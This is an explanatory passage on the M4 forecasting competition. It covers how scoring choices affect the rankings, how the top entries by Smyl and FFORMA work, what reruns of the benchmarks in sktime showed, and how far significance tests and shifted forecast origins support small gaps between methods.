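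An intermediate approach is to calculate OWA for each frequency and average the six results, weighted by the number of series. This gives 0.833 for Smyl's winning entry and 0.847 for Montero-Manso's entry, a gap of 0.014. The official totals are 0.821 and 0.838, in the same order but with a gap of 0.017.

The reason is easiest to see for one measure at a time. Let $w_f$ be the share of series with frequency $f$, $s_f$ the method's average error on them and $n_f$ Naive2's. The official ratio is then

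$$\frac{\sum_f w_f s_f}{\sum_f w_f n_f}=\sum_f\left(\frac{w_f n_f}{\sum_g w_g n_g}\right)\frac{s_f}{n_f}$$

Each frequency's weight is therefore its share of Naive2's total error rather than its share of the series. This favours methods that do well where Naive2's errors are large. Yearly series have high errors, especially in MASE. Both leading entries improved on Naive2 more on yearly series than on quarterly or monthly ones, so this weighting lowers their official scores.

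Comparing scores from different papers requires knowing which calculation each paper used, since a difference of 0.012 for the same forecasts is almost as large as the gap between first and second place. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), which describes a Python forecasting library and uses it to repeat part of M4, makes its calculation clear by writing out the averages in its formula.

### Alternative summaries

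Reporting each frequency separately removes the problem of weighting. The organisers did this too, and ranked the methods by domain. However, there may be no single winner, and the rankings for weekly and hourly data depend on only about 400 series each.

Giving all six frequencies equal weight produces a single ranking again, but it can change the winner. The documentation for beam, a program for analysing benchmark results, reports that the top M4 method depends on how the frequencies are pooled.

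The median-based OWAs that Egrioglu and Fildes publish by frequency show the same thing. When each frequency counts equally, they average 0.764 for Pawlikowski's entry, 0.812 for Montero-Manso's and 0.832 for Smyl's. Pawlikowski's lead comes entirely from the daily series, where his entry scores 0.710 and no other top-ten entry scores below 0.98. Equal weighting also makes each weekly series count as much as 134 monthly ones, which is hard to justify unless the user mainly forecasts weekly data.

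Medians limit the influence of extreme series. Card's median sMAPE is 6.67%, but its average is 11.92%, so a minority of difficult series accounts for much of the average. Egrioglu and Fildes argue that such skewed errors make the average unsuitable, and they recalculate OWA from medians. Montero-Manso's entry then moves ahead of Smyl's, with an OWA of 0.8037 against 0.8048.

Their own figures don't seem to support their conclusion that the rankings change dramatically. The rank correlation between the two OWA rankings of the top ten is 0.915, and a gap of 0.001 changed the winner. They also treat a correlation of 0.745 for monthly sMAPE as insignificant, although with ten methods any correlation above about 0.65 is significant at the 5% level.

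Skewness alone is not a reason to reject the average. If costs rise in proportion to errors, the total cost depends on the average error, which reflects how large the worst errors are, while the median does not.

Davydenko and Fildes found that this mattered in a study of almost 7,000 monthly demand forecasts for 412 household and personal care products. Managers had adjusted many of the forecasts by hand. Their changes reduced the median percentage error from 25.0% to 20.0% but increased the average percentage error from 34.5% to 37.2%, even after Davydenko and Fildes removed the most extreme 2%.

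Average ranks and the percentage of series on which a method comes first are also insensitive to extreme values. Hyndman and Koehler left both out of their comparison because neither shows how large the errors are. Among the ten entries that Egrioglu and Fildes compare, Smyl's has the lowest sMAPE on 18.5% of series. The entry by Diego Pedregal and colleagues is next, with 14.2%, although it came tenth on OWA. The fifth-placed entry has the smallest share, 6.8%.

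Ranks also depend on which other methods take part. Suppose method A beats method B on two series out of three. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two methods that come just behind B on every series. On the third series A drops from second to fourth, so its average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67. B is now ahead, although neither method's forecasts have changed.

Davydenko and Fildes recommend dividing a method's mean absolute error on each series by the benchmark's and taking the geometric mean of the ratios, with more weight for series that have more forecasts. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 then average 1, whichever method is the benchmark. On the product data, the managers' adjustments reduced errors by 10% on this measure and about 6% on MASE, which fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

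The geometric mean fails if a method has no error on some series, because one ratio of zero makes the result zero. It also gives large failures little weight. If a method halves the benchmark's error on four series and makes it ten times as large on a fifth, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.91, an apparent improvement of 9%. The arithmetic mean is 2.4.

Taking the geometric mean of individual errors, rather than of each series' average error, makes this worse. In a simulation by Davydenko and Fildes, two methods had errors with the same variance, but one had more very small and very large errors. The geometric mean rated that method 31% better. They found that the distortion becomes negligible when errors are first averaged within each series over more than four forecasts, and every M4 series has at least six.

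### Extreme errors

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, objects that average error does not account for extremes. Suppose method A misses the demand for each of 100 products by 10 units, while method B misses 99 of them by 5 units and the last by 400. B has the lower average error, 8.95 against 10, but a miss of 400 could bankrupt a small supplier. sMAPE would understate this risk further because it has an upper limit. B would look even better if the methods were compared by median, rank or geometric mean.

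The objection is strongest where losses grow faster than errors, as they do for a firm that can absorb many small mistakes but not one large one. Many extreme errors in M4 probably come from unforeseeable shocks, but all methods faced the same shocks, so comparing their largest errors would show which methods also make large errors for other reasons. The organisers could have reported, for example, each method's average error on its worst 1% of series, which would be about 1,000 series for the whole competition but only three or four for the weekly data.

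## What M4 found and what changed when it was rerun

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won M4 with an OWA of 0.821. The table gives the official scores from the organisers' full results paper for the top five entries, the best purely statistical entry, the best pure machine learning entry, and two benchmarks.

| Entry | Place | Type | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 1 | Exponential smoothing with a neural network | 11.374 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
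| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 2 | Combination with learned weights | 11.720 | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 3 | Combination of statistical methods | 11.845 | 1.547 | 0.841 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 4 | Combination of statistical methods | 11.695 | 1.571 | 0.842 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 5 | Combination of statistical methods | 11.836 | 1.554 | 0.843 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | 8 | Best single statistical method | 11.986 | 1.601 | 0.861 |
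| Comb | | Benchmark | 12.555 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| Trotta | | Best pure machine learning entry | 12.894 | 1.682 | 0.915 |
| Naive2 | | Benchmark | 13.564 | 1.912 | 1.000 |

Smyl's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's, a gap the organisers described as close to 10%. His advantage over Comb was smaller on MASE (7.6%) and OWA (8.6%). He finished 0.017 ahead of the runner-up on OWA, and 0.005 separated second place from fifth. On sMAPE alone, Jaganathan and Prakash would have come second.

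### The success of combinations

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos published the first results in 2018 and listed the accuracy of combinations as their first finding. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 averaged the forecasts of several methods, mostly statistical ones. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions* calls combination "the king of the M4". The count alone is weak evidence, because it depends on how many entrants submitted combinations.

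Comb is better evidence for averaging, since the three methods it averages were also separate benchmarks. Simple smoothing had an sMAPE of 13.09, Holt 13.77 and damped smoothing 12.66. Comb scored 12.55, lower than all three. Averaging helps when methods miss in opposite directions. If one method forecasts 96 bicycles, another forecasts 86 and the shop sells 90, the errors are 6 and 4, but the average forecast of 91 is only 1 too high.

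Castle and colleagues found the same with their own methods. Their entry, Card, had an OWA of 0.865. Adding THIMA.log, which has the same OWA, to the average lowers the score to 0.849, which would have moved them from ninth place to seventh. They built this version after the organisers had released the outcomes, so it is not a fair competition result, but it shows how much combining two equally accurate methods can improve the forecasts.

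Many entries near the top had similar averages. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) examines the 48,000 monthly series and treats each method's percentage improvement on Naive2 like the return on an investment. Smyl's entry was the most robust on MASE, with the highest average improvement relative to how much the improvement varied. But even the best methods rarely achieved an improvement that no other method came close to.

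### How the winning method works

For a monthly series, Smyl starts with two smoothing equations:

$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}\qquad\qquad s_{t+12}=\beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t$$

$\ell_t$ is the level, $s_t$ is the seasonal factor for that month, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are smoothing weights between 0 and 1. Suppose the bicycle shop's level was 90 after February, its factor for March is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If March sales are 80, the seasonally adjusted figure is 100, so the level rises to 95. The second equation then revises the factor for the following March. Unlike Holt's equations, these have no slope. Smyl used the neural network to model the trend instead, so the trend can be a curve as well as a straight line.

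The network receives a window of recent values, at least twelve months long for monthly series. Smyl divides each value by the latest level and by its own seasonal factor, then takes the logarithm. A seasonally adjusted value 5% below the level becomes about −0.05, whether the shop sells ten bicycles a month or 100,000. He avoided the common practice of scaling every series to run from 0 to 1, because that would make growth from 100 to 110 look much like growth from 100 to 200.

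The network returns all 18 monthly forecasts at once, on the same logarithmic scale. To convert them back, Smyl reverses the earlier steps:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=e^{\,n_h}\;\ell_T\;s_{T+h}$$

where $n_h$ is the network's output for step $h$. If the outputs for April, May and June are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the level is 95 and the seasonal factors are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the forecasts are 96.0, 106.6 and 117.5 bicycles.

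Smyl's program estimated the seasonal adjustment and the network together, whereas forecasters often remove seasonality first and train a network on the result. It repeatedly changed the smoothing weights, the starting seasonal factors and the network's weights by small amounts that reduced the forecast error. Each monthly series had 14 numbers of its own (twelve starting factors and two smoothing weights) and shared the network's weights with other series. The program therefore chose the seasonal adjustment that led to the best forecasts. Smyl considered standard adjustment methods least reliable near the end of a series, the part that matters most for forecasting.

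His earlier work supports this explanation. On the M3 data, he had trained networks on seasonally adjusted series. The networks beat the classical methods on yearly series, which need no adjustment, but not on monthly ones.

Smyl used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common type of recurrent network. They process a series one step at a time and carry forward a state, here a list of 30 to 50 numbers that acts as memory. An ordinary LSTM updates its state from the previous step. The four layers of the monthly version used the states from one, three, six and twelve steps earlier, respectively, so the last layer had direct access to its state from a year before. In his tests, ordinary LSTMs were slightly less accurate, and networks without a state considerably less so.

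Smyl also added a penalty for sudden changes in the growth of the level. Without it, the level can include some of the seasonal pattern, which the network then fits instead of the trend. He thinks he might not have won without this penalty.

Finally, he averaged many forecasts. He trained each model six to nine times from different random starting points and kept the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data in each run. That makes between 24 and 45 forecasts for a monthly value. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly series he also trained several networks at once and let them specialise:

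1. He gave each network a random part of the series, for example half of them.
2. After a round of training, he measured how well every network forecast the known history of every series.
3. He reassigned each series to the networks that had done best on it, for example the best four out of five, and trained again.
4. He stopped when the error on withheld values began to rise, and averaged the forecasts of each series' best networks.

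Smyl's entry is therefore also a combination, although the organisers classified it as a hybrid. His paper gives no scores for versions without the shared network, the joint estimation or the averaging, so we can't tell how much each contributed to his lead. He suspects he tuned some of the design too closely to his own tests, and expects a more standard network would have worked well for monthly series too.

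### How the runner-up works

FFORMA, the runner-up, combines forecasts from existing methods, using machine learning to set the weight of each. By the organisers' count, its pool contained seven statistical methods and one machine learning method. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) divides the procedure into two phases. Hyndman, the critic of sMAPE, is one of the paper's four authors.

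In the first phase, the program learns from series whose outcomes are known. Entrants could create such data by withholding the last values of each history. Every method in the pool forecasts the withheld values, which gives its error on each series. The program also computes features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. It then learns a rule that turns these features into weights for the methods, to minimize the average error of the weighted forecasts.

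The rule is a set of gradient-boosted trees, as Montero-Manso (2018) explains in *Methodology*. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether seasonality is strong and whether the history is long, and raises or lowers each method's weight according to the results. The program adds small trees one after another, each correcting part of the remaining error.

In the second phase, the program calculates the features of a new series, looks up the weights and uses them to average the forecasts. Suppose the weights for the bicycle shop are 0.5 for ARIMA, 0.3 for Theta and 0.2 for the seasonal variant of Naive, and these methods forecast 96, 90 and 80 bicycles for April. The combined forecast is 48 + 27 + 16 = 91 bicycles.

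FFORMA is a global method because it learns its weighting rule from many series, even though the statistical methods in its pool are local. It can weight those methods differently for a smooth yearly series and a strongly seasonal hourly one, whereas an equal average such as Comb uses the same weights for both. It also does not have to rely on a single method for each series.

Both leading entries needed a lot of computing. The organisers reran most of the methods on standard hardware, and SAS reports on its forecasting blog that Naive took 12 seconds for all 100,000 series, Smyl's method about six days and FFORMA 32 days. The entry by Legaki and Koutsouri took 25 minutes. It applies the Theta method after a Box–Cox transformation, which for most series is little more than a choice between logarithms and the original values. Its OWA is only 0.023 worse than FFORMA's, so a company that needs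 new forecasts every night might prefer it.

The top two entries also produced very good 95% prediction intervals, and Smyl's were the most precise. But his intervals were slightly too high, so more outcomes fell below the lower limit than above the upper one.

### Results by frequency

The next table gives the OWA by frequency. The figures for the two leaders and Trotta come from *Forecasting with sktime*. The other two rows are derived from the published scores that the paper compares with its own.

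| Entry | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.851 | 1.046 | 0.440 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.796 | 1.019 | 0.484 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | 0.788 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.012 |
| Trotta | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.996 | 1.071 | 0.634 |
| Comb | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.978 | 1.556 |

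Smyl won because of the yearly and monthly series, where his OWA was about 0.02 lower than FFORMA's. The two tied on quarterly series, and FFORMA was clearly better on weekly series. Both lost to Naive2 on daily series, where Smyl's OWA of 1.046 means his errors were almost 5% larger than Naive2's. This hardly affected the final ranking, because submitting Naive2's forecasts for the daily series would have improved his overall OWA by only about 0.002.

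Smyl admits that he concentrated on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series. After the competition he found that the smoothing weights of his daily and weekly models were still changing when training ended. He let them change three times as fast, which brought his accuracy on both frequencies up to the level of the best benchmarks.

His treatment of the daily series may also have been a problem. He describes the daily model as non-seasonal in the text of his paper but lists a seasonal period of seven in the table of settings. If he used a seven-day cycle, it would have been a poor fit for financial series with five observations a week. Castle and colleagues had built a cycle of twelve five-day weeks into their entry and found that it did not help.

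The differences between methods were largest on the hourly series. Smyl more than halved Naive2's errors by modelling a daily and a weekly cycle together. Comb did much worse than Naive2 because it included Holt's method, which extended the latest slope for 48 hours and had an OWA above 2.6. This result supports Castle and colleagues' recommendation to average only "non-poisonous" methods. Trotta's OWA of 0.634 was much better than Comb's, but slightly worse than the 0.628 achieved by repeating the previous day's values.

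Smyl's shared network had only 359 weekly series to learn from, but this can't fully explain his weaker weekly result, because he did better on the hourly data with only 414 series. The hourly series have strong daily and weekly patterns, which a network can learn from a small collection.

The ranking of the top methods also depends on which series of a given frequency the analyst includes. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) rescored the published forecasts on a sample of 1,000 monthly series with fairly long histories. FFORMA came first with an OWA of 0.831, followed by Jaganathan and Prakash with 0.841 and Smyl with 0.848. On all 48,000 monthly series, Smyl was ahead of FFORMA by 0.022.

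Chance may explain the reversal, since the entries' scores on the sample differ from their full monthly scores by up to 0.03. Or Smyl's advantage may lie in the short series, where a method has most to gain from what it has learned from other series. Reweighting the sample to match the range of lengths in the group it was drawn from did not change the order of the top four, but that doesn't settle the question because the sample included none of the shortest third of the monthly series.

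### Rerunning the benchmarks

In *Forecasting with sktime*, Markus Löning and Franz Király tested whether other software would reproduce the official results. They wrote new Python versions of all the benchmarks, the ARIMA procedure, and Legaki and Koutsouri's entry, leaving out only the automatic choice of an exponential smoothing model. The next table shows the published and rerun sMAPE for each method, followed by the percentage change at each frequency. A negative change means the rerun was more accurate. The published averages are calculated from the results for each frequency.

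| Method | Published | Rerun | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legaki and Koutsouri | 11.986 | 11.952 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Theta | 12.309 | 12.264 | −1.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Comb | 12.555 | 12.668 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.1 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Damped smoothing | 12.661 | 12.692 | +1.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
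| ARIMA | 12.669 | 12.992 | +1.6 | +4.6 | +2.4 | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Simple smoothing | 13.087 | 13.090 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naive2 | 13.564 | 13.564 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Holt | 13.775 | 14.160 | +4.1 | −1.5 | +3.9 | −3.4 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Recurrent network | 21.152 | 15.122 | −22.7 | −29.3 | −30.8 | −26.0 | −33.0 | −9.3 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 21.653 | 16.480 | −11.9 | −24.1 | −27.6 | −52.6 | −61.7 | −4.6 |

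All three naive methods matched the published scores exactly on both sMAPE and MASE, which shows that the data and the scoring were the same. Any differences in the other methods' scores must therefore come from how the programs fitted those methods. The MASE formula printed in the paper includes the withheld values in its scale, but the naive scores would not have matched under that formula, so the code must have used M4's version.

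The statistical methods' scores changed a little in the rerun, some for the better and some for the worse. Löning and Király report that the largest change in sMAPE was 4%, for Holt on yearly series, but their table shows a 4.6% change for ARIMA on quarterly series. ARIMA's MASE on weekly series improved by 11%. Löning and Király suggest that the search for the best smoothing weights may give slightly different results from run to run, and that the software packages differ or contain bugs. One of the Python packages returned wrong smoothing forecasts in a few cases. The Python and R versions of M4's own code also used different tests for seasonality.

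These changes are small, but many of the gaps in the ranking are also small. Comb's published sMAPE is 0.106 lower than damped smoothing's. In the rerun, Comb's score rose by 0.113, from 12.555 to 12.668, slightly worse than the published score for damped smoothing. Comb stayed ahead only because damped smoothing also got worse, and the gap between them shrank to 0.024. Much of Comb's increase came from Holt, one of its three members, whose score rose by 0.385.

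The rerun of Legaki and Koutsouri's entry had an OWA of 0.776 on yearly series, compared with 0.788 in the official results. Smyl's winning entry had an official score of 0.778. Changing the software therefore gave a simple local method about the same score as the winner on the yearly series, which make up almost a quarter of the data.

The changes in the two neural networks' results are much larger. Both networks are deliberately basic. They work on one series at a time, use only the last three values and forecast further ahead by treating their own forecasts as data. The multilayer perceptron is the simpler one because it has no memory. Its sMAPE on daily series was 9.3% in the official results and 3.6% in the rerun, compared with 3.0% for repeating the last value. Its MASE on weekly series fell from 13.6 to 2.7, which suggests that the original run produced absurd forecasts for a few series.

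The rerun improved both networks at all six frequencies, by 5% to 62%. Some variation is normal because training starts from random weights, but chance is unlikely to explain these improvements. Löning and Király think the likely reason is that the software libraries had improved since 2018. They did not run the old and new libraries side by side, so a difference in settings could also be the cause. In either case, the official scores are better evidence about one set of programs than about neural networks in general.

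### What M4 showed about machine learning

The organisers concluded in 2018 that pure machine learning had performed poorly. None of the six pure entries was more accurate than Comb, and only Trotta's beat Naive2. The rerun doesn't change this count, because the faulty networks were benchmarks, not entries. Better benchmarks wouldn't have reversed the conclusion either, since the improved recurrent network's sMAPE was still 11% higher than Naive2's, and the improved perceptron's was 21% higher. In the official results they were 56% and 60% higher, respectively, which made neural networks look far worse than they needed to.

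The finding is also less uniform than the overall scores suggest. Trotta's entry was a convolutional neural network, which looks for recurring local patterns in a series. It was 0.017 behind Comb overall, more than three times the runner-up's lead over fifth place, but it was slightly ahead of Comb on yearly series and far ahead on hourly ones. Six entries are also a small sample of what machine learning could do.

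Löning and Király then tested standard local machine learning algorithms, which learn from one series at a time. The best of them, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an OWA of 0.994 across all series, barely better than Naive2. On hourly series it scored 0.493, close to FFORMA's 0.484. The hourly series have at least 700 observations and clear cycles, so one series contains enough to learn from. Length alone is not enough, because the random forest did worse than Naive2 on daily series, with 1.078, although half of them have over 2,900 observations. For most M4 series, which are short, these results support the organisers' scepticism about local machine learning.

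Combining machine learning with statistics, as Smyl did, does not always improve forecasts. Löning and Király tried a simple combination, in which a random forest learned to predict the errors that Legaki and Koutsouri's method had made on the same series. By their calculation, which averages the scores of the six frequencies, this worsened the OWA from 0.876 to 0.925. It slightly improved forecasts for daily and hourly data but worsened them for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, probably because the forest was learning noise from only a few dozen observations.

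Both of the leading entries learned from many series at once, which is the most obvious difference between them and these failed attempts. Löning and Király reasonably complain that M4 compared such methods with local ones, which fit each series separately, without saying so. The organisers labelled methods "statistical" or "machine learning" in their findings, but almost all the statistical methods were local, so the labels partly reflected whether a method learned from one series or many.

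Learning from many series was not enough by itself either. According to Löning and Király, most of M4's machine learning entries learned this way, and the pure ones still lost to Comb. Smyl and FFORMA differed from them by also using statistical methods for the parts those methods do well. Smyl's smoothing equations handled the level and seasonality of each series, and FFORMA's pool supplied complete forecasts. Two successful entries are too few to prove that this caused their success, especially as both also averaged many forecasts.

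The 2018 results therefore support only the claim that, on mostly short, unrelated series without dates or outside information, the pure machine learning methods submitted were less accurate than an average of three smoothing methods. They do not support the claim that neural networks are unsuited to forecasting, since Smyl's winning entry used one for its trend, and pure neural networks have since beaten its score on the same data.

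## How much a small gap can show

Smyl won M4 by 0.017 on OWA, and only 0.005 separated second place from fifth. Anyone can recompute these scores, so the arithmetic is not in doubt. What such a small gap means depends on what a reader wants to conclude from it:

- Could chance have produced the gap, if the methods are equally good on series of this kind?
- Would it survive a different forecast origin?
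- Would it hold on other data?
- Is it large enough to matter to someone who uses the forecasts?

Significance tests address chance. They reveal little about other origins or other data, and nothing about usefulness.

### Comparing two methods series by series

Some series are harder than others for every method. A fair comparison removes this shared difficulty by subtracting one method's error from the other's on each series. The figures below are invented.

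| Series | sMAPE of A | sMAPE of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread sales | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Ski hire | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Bicycle sales | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Hotel stays | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| Car registrations | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The standard error measures how far an average would typically move if we drew another sample of series. If we treated the two columns of scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be 6.4 points, because the scores range from 4 to 31. The paired differences range only from −1 to 2. Their standard deviation is 1.22, and dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.55. The gap of 1 is therefore 1.8 standard errors, which is still not significant at the usual 5% level. Significance at that level requires 2.8 standard errors with five series and about 2 with many.

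M4 has far more series, so its standard errors are much smaller. If the paired sMAPE differences between two entries have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the mean difference over 100,000 independent series is 5 divided by the square root of 100,000, or about 0.016 points.

The assumed standard deviation of 5 points is realistic. *Forecasting with sktime* gives standard errors for the paired differences between the published and rerun forecasts of each benchmark. For Comb, these imply a standard deviation of 3.5 points on monthly series and 6.4 on yearly ones. For ARIMA, the standard deviations are 7.7 and 8.8, even though the published and rerun forecasts come from versions of the same method.

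### Series that share the same events

The assumption of independence is much less safe. If many series run into the same recession, a method that damps trends may gain on thousands of them at once, and those gains are not thousands of separate pieces of evidence. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between series, the standard error of their mean over $N$ series is

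$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt N}\,\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With $s=5$ and $N=100{,}000$, a correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard error from 0.016 to 0.16. The 100,000 series then contain about as much information as 990 independent ones. Collecting more series hardly helps, because 10,000 would already give a standard error of 0.166, and it can't fall below $s\sqrt\rho$, which is 0.158 here.

A correlation of 0.001 would be too small to see in any pair of series, and an average of that size could easily arise. If the series fell into 100 equal groups, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, the average over all pairs would be about 0.001.

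The next table applies both standard errors to gaps in the official sMAPE scores. It is only an illustration, because the true standard deviation and correlation differ from pair to pair.

| Better method | Compared with | Gap in sMAPE | Standard errors if independent | Standard errors if correlation is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | Montero-Manso and colleagues | 0.346 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | Pawlikowski and colleagues | 0.125 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
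| Comb | Damped smoothing | 0.106 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | Pawlikowski and colleagues | 0.009 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Smyl's lead passes the usual significance threshold whether the series are independent or very slightly correlated, though only just in the last column. The runner-up's lead over third place is far past the threshold if the series are independent, but well within what chance could produce if they are very slightly correlated.

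Löning and Király warn that it is implausible to assume M4's series are independent and identically distributed, and they urge caution about their own test results. They also point to a second source of dependence. A global method uses the same learned weights for many series, so a flaw in those weights affects its errors on all of them.

An analyst could check how much this matters. The organisers' repository now lists the starting dates, so the analyst could group the series by end date and average the paired differences within each group. If these averages vary more than they would if the series were independent, the simple standard error is too small.

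### Tests based on ranks

A few very bad forecasts can dominate an average, so many researchers test ranks instead. The Friedman test ranks all methods on each series and then averages each method's ranks. It checks whether these averages differ more than they would if every order were equally likely on every series. If they do, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs of methods responsible. It treats two methods as different if their average ranks are further apart than

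$$\text{CD}=q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ the number of series and $q$ a constant that grows slowly with $k$. With twelve methods and a 5% level, $q$ is 3.27. The critical difference is then 0.05 places for 100,000 series, but 0.82 places for M4's 414 hourly series.

Multiple comparisons with the best, another test that forecasters often use, also starts from average ranks. It puts an interval around each method's average rank and counts a method as significantly worse than the leader if their intervals do not overlap. This suits a competition, where most readers want to know which entries are as good as the best one, but it does not show whether tenth place is better than eleventh. All these tests assume independent series, so correlation between series makes their thresholds too low as well.

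A method can have a better rank than another but a larger average error. Löning and Király report both measures for the twelve methods they reran on all of M4, six of which appear here.

| Method (rerun) | Average sMAPE | Average rank out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Comb | 12.668 | 5.73 |
| ARIMA | 12.992 | 5.75 |
| Simple smoothing | 13.090 | 6.79 |
| Naive2 | 13.564 | 7.03 |
| Holt | 14.160 | 6.00 |
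| Recurrent network | 15.122 | 6.78 |

Holt's average sMAPE is more than a point worse than that of simple smoothing, but its average rank is 0.79 places better, about fifteen times the critical difference. Holt tends to rank ahead but occasionally fails badly, as one would expect of a method that extends the latest slope without limit. Holt would be significantly better on a rank test, while simple smoothing would probably do better on a test of average errors. These results would not conflict, because the tests measure different things. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which ranking selects a method that is marginally better on every series except one, where it is drastically worse.

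The Wilcoxon signed-rank test makes some use of the size of the differences. It compares two methods at a time, so the other entrants can't affect the result. The analyst ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks for each method's wins. In the invented example, the three differences of size 1 share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets 2, and the two differences of size 2 each get 4.5. Method A's wins add up to 13 and B's single win to 2, whereas equally good methods would tend to get about 7.5 each. This is not significant, because with only five series, one method or the other would win on all five by chance once in sixteen times. The test also assumes that the differences between equally good methods are symmetric around zero, which is doubtful if one of the methods sometimes fails badly.

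Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so if every pair is tested at the 5% level, about three would look significant even if all the methods were equally good. Holm's correction guards against this. It uses each pair's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the methods are equally good. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

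### A random forest on the hourly series

Löning and Király, who extended the organisers' statistical analysis of M4, applied these tests to the hourly series. Their random forest had an OWA of 0.493 there, close to FFORMA's 0.484 but further from Smyl's 0.440. In the Nemenyi test on sMAPE ranks, the forest was significantly better than the statistical methods but not significantly different from either of M4's top two entries.

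The Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction is less favourable. Löning and Király list the pairs of methods for which it found no significant difference. The list includes the forest and FFORMA (p = 0.47) and FFORMA and Smyl (p = 0.32), but not the forest and Smyl, so their difference was significant on this test. FFORMA can be statistically indistinguishable from two methods that differ from each other, because a non-significant result means only that the data did not show a difference, not that the methods are equal.

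The same list shows how strict the correction can be. The comparison between the forest and a version that used boosted trees had a p-value of 0.010, which would be significant on its own but was not after the correction. Five pairs remained when the procedure reached it, so the threshold was 0.05 divided by five, or 0.01, and the exact p-value must have been slightly above that.

The Nemenyi result is only weak evidence that the forest was as good as M4's winner. The test used 414 series and had a critical difference of most of a rank, so it will miss many real differences, and the forest's OWA was 12% higher than Smyl's. Löning and Király also scored 18 machine learning variants on the same outcomes, and the forest was the best of them on hourly data. Picking the best of many variants after seeing the results tends to make it look better than it is.

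### Moving the forecast origin

Each M4 series has a single forecast origin, so the competition can't show how its ranking would change if the forecasts had started at another time. Castle and colleagues investigated this with the yearly data from M3 and M4, using Naive2, the Theta method and two Theta variants. They withheld the last twelve observations of each series and forecast one year ahead, then withheld eleven and forecast again, and so on down to one.

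The average errors varied about as much in M4, with 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, with 645. If the series had been independent, chance variation in M4 should have been about a sixth as large. The methods' rankings also changed as the forecast origin moved. Castle and colleagues conclude that rankings could be about as uncertain in M4 as in M3, and that success on one sample is not enough.

They judged the variation from graphs rather than with a formal test, but their simulation supports the explanation that real series share the same shocks. When they simulated 10,000 yearly series with independent shocks, the methods' relative accuracy was much more stable from one forecast origin to the next than with the real series.

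Moving the forecast origin by just one period can change the ranking of methods. The table gives the sMAPE of three related methods on M3, first with the full data and then with the last observation removed to move the origin back one period. Theta.log is the Theta method with a simple rule for taking logarithms.

| Method | Yearly | Yearly, one earlier | Quarterly | Quarterly, one earlier | Monthly | Monthly, one earlier |
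|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 16.72 | 17.07 | 9.24 | 9.26 | 13.91 | 13.61 |
| Theta.log | 16.00 | 15.91 | 9.15 | 9.26 | 13.57 | 13.22 |
| THIMA.log | 16.10 | 15.61 | 9.19 | 9.07 | 13.75 | 13.22 |

With the full data, Theta.log is the most accurate at all three frequencies. One period earlier, THIMA.log leads on yearly and quarterly series and ties on monthly ones. On yearly series, its lead over Theta grows from 0.62 to 1.46 points.

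This affected Card, the entry by Castle and her colleagues. They tested it before the deadline by withholding further observations from the histories, so the test covered an earlier period than the one the organisers would score. Card's yearly forecasts then did worse than they had expected, and they blame part of this on the difference between the two periods. They had considered adding a forecast similar to Theta's but decided against it, which they later called a mistake. When they compared Card with THIMA.log at a range of origins, THIMA.log was ahead only for a short stretch of the yearly data, which included M4's origin. The two methods' identical OWA is therefore partly due to where that origin happened to fall.

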